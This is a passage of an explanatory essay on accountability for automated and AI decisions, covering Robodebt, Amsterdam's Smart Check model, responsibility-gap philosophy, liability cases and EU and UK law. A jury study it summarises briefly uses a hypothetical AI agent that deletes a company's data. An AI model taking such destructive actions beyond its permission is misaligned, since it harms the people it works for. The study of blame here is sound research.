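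Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. He allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. He also admitted a new group of claimants, people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", but the misfeasance claim was settled without a trial.

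About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the Robodebt class action settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After a A$35 million commission for the company that financed the case, the average payment is about A$3,500. Total redress is about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts refunded or cancelled, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government originally promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

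### A risk score and a law that multiplied small mistakes

Software played a smaller role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than many accounts suggest. The tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many went into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

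The Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and foreign nationals were treated as a higher risk. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International later reported that the reviewing officials received no explanation of the scores, which left them no means of judging whether a high score was justified.

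But officials decided whether a parent had to repay money, and a high score alone did not require it. They read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 might have to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also refused many parents repayment plans by classing their mistakes as deliberate or grossly negligent. Some parents came under investigation because they used a particular childcare agency, whatever their score.

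A Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal in 2020 blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges. The law made parents repay their whole benefit if they could not prove part of their claim. This rule would still have ruined families if the tax office had chosen cases at random, though fewer of them would have been migrants. If parents had only had to repay the part they could not prove, a biased score would still have singled out migrants, but for far smaller demands. The headline figure of 35,000 people therefore cannot be read as the number the model harmed.

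### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these failures when they developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers made these selections at the time. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and by the city's figures more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

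The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, an employee checked every flag before an investigation began, and another made the final decision on the application. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project anyway, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

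The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code for Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and had the city run tests on confidential data. It describes the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city trained the model on past investigations, then tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

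The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Among the people flagged, however, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others were flagged wrongly, so by that measure Dutch applicants were the disadvantaged group. As with COMPAS, the two measures conflict because the groups' recorded base rates differed. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating.

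The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before automating. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to investigate Dutch nationals and women needlessly.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened any link the model had learned between problems and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. The nationality gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, objected that the model could still treat smaller groups, such as migrant women, unfairly.

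In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on about 1,600 new applications, and the direction of the bias changed again.

| Who screened the applications | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model, past applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Men; nationality gap almost gone |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

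Women in the pilot were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, which could easily be chance. For example, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women, the model might have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. Lighthouse Reports describes the nationality gap as substantial, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that gap.

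The accuracy of all these rates also depends on the investigators' verdicts being correct. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants' paperwork, fewer of the flags on migrants would be counted as mistakes, and both the caseworkers and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants.

Accounts differ on how accurate the model was. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam describes it as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the model was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

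Too low a threshold probably explains at least some of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Its flags will be right 78% of the time if half of all applications need investigating, but only 21% of the time if 7% do. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

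Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had just measured. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam promised to study human bias in the process, then postponed the study several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that returning to the old process was also a decision.

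### How machine and human bias are found and repaired

Robodebt repeated the same mistake wherever earnings were uneven, whereas individual caseworkers' misunderstandings tend to differ. But people can also apply a bad rule uniformly, as Dutch officials and judges did with all-or-nothing repayment. In Australia, automation made it cheap to apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

Machine bias is easier to measure than human bias if someone has the data. Obermeyer's team could compare every patient's score with the patient's later health, and the algorithm's manufacturer could repeat the test on millions more patients. Amsterdam had its caseworkers' decisions on file but checked them for bias only while building a system to replace them. Many organisations do not check for bias at all. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model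 disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer urges manufacturers to run basic audits before a product reaches patients. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts is more sceptical and argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. Amsterdam's experience supports both views. Tests on old applications exposed the first model's bias before it affected anyone, but a bias in the opposite direction appeared only when real applicants were involved.

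Finding an error early does not ensure that anyone will act on it. Robodebt continued for almost three years after public criticism in 2016, while Amsterdam stopped Smart Check within months of starting the pilot. Amsterdam had made the absence of bias a condition of continuing and had little stake in the outcome, whereas Australian ministers had a savings measure to defend.

Appeals worked badly against Robodebt because they corrected one debt at a time while the system kept producing others. Appeals against human decisions have the same weakness, since a successful appeal against one official may not change how the next one decides. Patients whom the health software ranked too low did not even have a refusal to contest, because they were never offered extra care, so only an audit could reveal the error.

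Software's clearest advantage over human judgement is that it is easier to correct. Changing what the health algorithm was trained to predict removed most of its measured bias, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would have been slower and less certain. Corrections don't always work, however. In Smart Check, the correction for nationality made things worse for parents. Compensating people also takes much longer than correcting a rule. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the Australian settlement expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

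Governments set up public inquiries after disasters, so inquiries, like accident reports, do not show how often failures happen. Audits are skewed differently, because outsiders usually need the owner's cooperation. Amsterdam handed over its code immediately, while journalists had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material elsewhere, so careful organisations may be easier to audit than careless ones. Scattered human errors seldom lead to an inquiry, because there is no single rule or program to investigate.

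A city could make a fairer comparison by having investigators re-examine a random sample of applications without knowing whether a caseworker or a model had screened them. The sample would have to include applications that neither had flagged, because the comparison would otherwise leave out problems that both had missed.

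## Who is held responsible when a machine decides

Robodebt's victims got their money back, but the claim that officials had knowingly exceeded their powers ended in a settlement, so no court decided who was to blame. A person or company can pay for harm without accepting blame, and can explain a decision without doing either. Payment and explanation are mostly legal matters. Blame is harder to assign, because some philosophers argue that nobody deserves it when a machine that learns for itself causes harm.

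### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) gave that name to situations in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for using it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect.
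3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. The manufacturer cannot predict these changes, and no manual describes them to the operator.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame when the machine does harm.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's performance will improve over time, but the lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

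Matthias argues in a footnote that even if the manufacturer knows how often such lifts go wrong, this does not help to assign responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. Much of the later dispute is about whether foreseeing a rate of errors is enough to hold someone responsible.

Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning in *Killer robots* to weapons that choose their own targets. He considers three candidates for blame if such a weapon commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it learns later, any more than parents control their grown-up children. The commanding officer did not choose the target. The machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if someone can be held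 responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks societies will not give up learning machines, and that morality and law will have to adapt.

### Makers and users who knowingly take a risk

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that people can be blamed for harm they could not control at the moment it happened. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, even if nobody can predict when or where. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may still be nobody to blame if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

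This reply works best when the risk was unreasonable. A company with good evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers is taking a reasonable risk by putting them on the road. We do not usually blame someone who takes a reasonable risk that turns out badly, such as a surgeon whose patient dies of a known complication. Nobody may be to blame for some of these cars' crashes, as was already true of many accidents before machines could learn.

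Lauwaert and Oimann say that the most obvious person to blame for a self-driving car's mistake is its occupant. That is hard to accept when the occupant is a passenger in a driverless taxi, who knows far less about the risk than the company does and cannot reduce it. Their reasoning about knowledge and choice suggests that the company should be held responsible first.

The third step of Matthias's argument also does not describe most of the systems that have done serious harm. The 737 MAX's software and Robodebt's income averaging followed fixed rules. Uber's test car had learned components, but investigators traced the crash to choices Uber's engineers had made. People could have foreseen the problem in each case, and in Robodebt they were warned about it.

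The law can also make someone pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which are legally objects even though they can injure people. In many places, owners must pay for a dog bite however careful they were, and employers generally pay for harm their staff negligently cause at work. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor gave the classic justification for holding manufacturers liable without fault, which is that they can insure against injuries and spread the cost across everyone who buys the product.

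No-fault liability compensates victims without identifying a culprit. Lauwaert and Oimann think this matters less than people assume, because engineers can often prevent a repeat without anyone being punished, and a society can honour the dead in other ways, such as funerals. But some families of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes went to court to demand a criminal trial, even though they had been offered compensation.

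### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a different danger, that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. A column in The Observer applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of Air France 447 and the safety driver in Uber's test car.

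Only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a criminal charge after an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, although she and the company shared the fault. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one some months earlier, which left nobody else in the car to notice if Vasquez looked away. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

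Prosecutors may find it easier to charge one inattentive person than a company whose failings are spread across many employees. Lauwaert and Oimann call this the problem of many hands and distinguish it from a responsibility gap. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, crew members had left its doors open and failed to check them, and its designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how responsible each one was.

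A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, which a criminal court cannot do. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had pressed the accelerator and overridden the car's cruise control. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

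The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, who had been careless, but still held the company partly responsible. Earlier cases had gone differently. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed two people in Gardena, California, also in 2019, prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and received probation.

Boeing's case tests both theories, because the pilots, who were nearest to the accidents, died in them. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX's software, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 a new deal allowed Boeing to avoid prosecution if it paid or invested more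 than $1.1 billion, including about $445 million for the victims' families. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he doubted that the deal served the public interest. Some families asked an appeals court to intervene.

The only individual to stand trial was Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator over pilot training. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His defence called him a scapegoat, which is close to Elish's idea, although he worked in an office rather than the cockpit. Blame can fall on a junior person inside the company as well as on the operator.

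Prosecutors charged Boeing with misleading officials, not with causing 346 deaths. Cruise similarly admitted in 2024 to filing a false report about the car that had dragged a woman in San Francisco, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Lying to a regulator is easier to prove because it depends on what particular people knew and wrote. A company that designs a dangerous system carelessly but reports on it honestly may face no criminal charge.

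### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

Experiments on blame give mixed results, partly because they test different situations. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Awad and co-authors described cars in which a person and an automated system shared the driving, and found that people blamed the system less than the human when both made a mistake. Franklin and co-authors found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in the situations they tested. People may therefore blame a machine more than a human when it drives alone, but less when the two share the driving. This would help companies that sell partial automation, since their customers still do some of the driving.

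Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the law does not allow it to be held at fault. They recruited 199 Americans to act as jurors and gave each two of four short cases about generative AI, such as a chatbot that leaked a manuscript or an AI agent that deleted a company's data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it.

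Among the 190 participants who passed the checks, 36% had assigned some fault to the AI. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user rather than to the company that ran it. Much of this came from participants who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% the victim or user received more than proportional scaling would give them.

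Three participants gave the same first answer for the leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Their second answers show how much the difference could matter. The last two columns assume a $100,000 loss and a user with no money.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives if each pays only their share | Victim receives if the company must cover the user |
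|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone scaled up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The last column is based on joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but not when jurors blame the victim. In places that still deny compensation to victims who are even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing under all three answers.

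The experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shifts may be people changing their minds for other reasons. The participants also judged alone from a paragraph of text, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing human qualities in such systems, and some participants blamed it just because it had done the damage. These results count against a popular explanation, suggested by the interview study *No One to Blame* (2026), that users shift accountability to AI systems because the systems behave like people.

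### Who answers under current law

Legislators have started to decide in advance who is responsible, instead of leaving courts to decide after each accident. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest. If the government has authorised a car as self-driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is on. The company that obtained the authorisation is accountable to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then reclaim the money from the manufacturer.

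The Act protects the person in the driver's seat from becoming a moral crumple zone, except after a handover. Their protection will therefore depend on how long the handover lasts, and the Air France crew struggled most just after one. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver used in most crash statistics. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

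In California, police who saw a driverless car break a traffic rule used to have nobody to ticket. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only contact the company. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the company with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which it must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice is not a fine, but it is useful as a record because the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. That is a much more serious threat to a large company than a traffic ticket, and the department's November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that it is willing to use this power.

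The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products sold or put into service after that date.

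Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the unforeseeable harm that worried Matthias may still go uncompensated. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It would help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, but someone who wrongly lost a benefit or was refused a loan would need a different law. Colorado has one for some of these cases. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its 2026 law divides fault between the developer and the deployer of an automated system when its use leads to unlawful discrimination in an important decision.

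To try to prevent such errors, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in courts, asylum cases, lending and welfare. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits and override or stop them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that the Act also names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. Organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

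These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. At the end of 2026, therefore, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI did not yet apply to the systems it was mainly written for.

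### Explaining a decision and testing it

People who want to hold an organisation to account for a decision first need to know how it was made. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, how it actually used their data. Handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim.

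American defendants have had less success. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) criticizes courts for often letting companies keep their code secret even when its output helped to convict someone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin court had considered his COMPAS score at sentencing although he could not examine how its developer had calculated it. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge because the score was only one of the factors the judge had considered.

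An explanation may be of little use to someone who cannot check it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of her short credit history and high debts. She understands the reason but cannot tell whether the lender used correct data or treated similar applicants the same way. Stewart proposes a right to test the system by changing some inputs and seeing whether the decision changes. The owner would not have to reveal the code.

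A right to test would have exposed Robodebt's mistake quickly. A claimant could have entered the same annual income twice, once spread evenly over the year and once earned entirely before the benefit began, and the system would have calculated the same debt. Testing would not have exposed the fault in the American health software, which was in its choice of target. A patient who changed their own details would have seen the score change sensibly, and only a comparison of many patients revealed the bias. Individual tests and audits therefore find different faults. A right to test could also help people cheat, for example by showing them which false answer gets a loan approved, and Stewart suggests allowing only licensed representatives to run tests when that risk is high.

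Stewart's evidence comes from 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about the system won 101 out of 109, and people who obtained none won one out of 11. This gap is weak evidence of what a new right would achieve. Stewart coded all the cases alone and acknowledges that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so people with a strong case would often qualify for that reason alone.

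### What a human in the loop can do

Organisations often respond to worries about responsibility by having a person approve or review the machine's decisions, an arrangement known as keeping a human in the loop. Ben Green examined 41 government policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments show people do badly. In his view, the policies therefore do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use and by shifting blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who approved its decisions.

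Matthias notes that a machine for diagnosing lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no expert is available there to check it. Sparrow expects armies to remove human overseers as soon as combat becomes too fast for them. He adds that even a pilot who decides whether to fire still depends on the computer if it identifies the target.

Oversight becomes harder to justify as machines improve. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a system's wrong decisions but also reverses 1% of its right ones. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and introduces nine. If it gets only 20 wrong, the reviewer corrects six and introduces about ten, so the review increases the total number of errors.

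The best reply to Green is that overseers can do more than catch ordinary errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several other roles in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), including keeping a system running when it breaks down, giving reasons, treating people with respect and slowing down a process that is moving too fast. A reviewer who cannot improve on a risk score may still notice that a whole category of claims is going wrong, or that a debt letter has gone to someone in hospital. Some overseers also correct errors well, like the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm.

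This reply is convincing only for oversight designed around a particular job. Most of the bail judges did harm by overriding the algorithm, as did the remote worker who sent a Waymo past a school bus. Green would require a public agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works, and then let the public review its case. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective but does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch or cause. An organisation could test this cheaply by inserting known errors into a sample of cases, as researchers do in laboratory experiments.

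### Decisions that people may be owed by a person

Some critics reject the assumption behind all of these remedies, which is that a machine's decision is acceptable if it is accurate and someone answers for it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve emotion and moral judgement, which machines lack, and that automation pushes such decisions towards whatever is easy to count. They do not extend the argument to most uses of automation in driving or manufacturing.

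A score that leaves out the reasons behind a person's record is missing private information, but whether that makes its decisions worse is an empirical question. A more radical objection is that people are owed a human decision even if a machine's would be more accurate. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think that in a democracy, the person who passes judgement should be someone who could be judged in turn. Unlike a machine, however good its predictions, a judge who sends someone to prison knows what it means to lose one's freedom and could in principle be put on trial too.

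Cass Sunstein, by contrast, defends algorithms on grounds of consistency. Solove and Matsumi quote him as saying that they "prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors". The Colombians whose asylum claims depended on which Miami judge they were assigned all got a human decision, but nobody could have given a refused applicant a good reason why another with a similar story was allowed to stay. Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better than a right to a human one.

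Consistency has value only if the rule is good, and Robodebt applied a bad rule consistently. But the argument for a human decision assumes a judge who listens, and many people never meet one. Judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study usually decided from a written report before the hearing. It is hard to see what dignity a defendant would lose if software read the report instead. The argument is much stronger for a sentencing hearing, where the judge condemns a crime on the community's behalf and may show mercy, than for predicting who will miss a court date. It is weakest for reading a medical scan, where patients mainly want the right answer.

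Requiring a human decision can also increase errors. If a machine wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims and officials wrongly refuse 10%, letting only officials decide means five more wrongful refusals for every 100 valid claims, including claims from people who would have preferred the machine. One way to avoid imposing this higher error rate on people is to let each person choose between the machine and an official. The GDPR comes close to this for some fully automated decisions, since people can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

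A benefits office could go further and let human reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. Asking for a human review could then never leave a claimant worse off, and the reviewer could still act on facts the machine lacked. Some invalid claims would succeed on review, and generous reviewers would approve more of them than strict ones, so some of the noise would return. Courts could not adopt this rule as easily, because a defendant wrongly released on review may harm someone who had no say in the choice.
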